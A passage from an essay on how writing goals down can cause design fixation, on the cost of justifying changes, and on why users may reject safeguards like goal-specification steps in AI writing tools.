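Writing goals down can also cause fixation. Gmeiner and colleagues cite research in which designers using parametric tools, which define a shape through adjustable values and rules, worked from the top down and changed their goals less often than designers who modelled shapes directly. A strict brief might also have stopped Dorst and Cross's train designer from extending the task to the toilets. A brief that describes a purpose leaves more room for such changes than one that names a solution, such as "hold the pump to the wall", which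 rules out standing the pump on the floor.

Having to justify every change could make the engineer try fewer ideas. She could experiment freely and log only the changes she means to keep, but by then she may already be attached to them. Logging earlier would catch more goal shifts but also interrupt more exploration, and nobody has measured what timing works best.

People may also reject safeguards that work. The writers who specified their goals first did better work but rated the AI as less helpful, so a software company that judged the extra step by user ratings might remove it. Sometimes the simpler option is better. Twelve of VideoMaker's 30 users thought that it suited complex stories but that the basic tool was better for simple ideas. Similarly, a three-person review is hard to justify for a single $35 bracket but much easier to justify for an order of five thousand.
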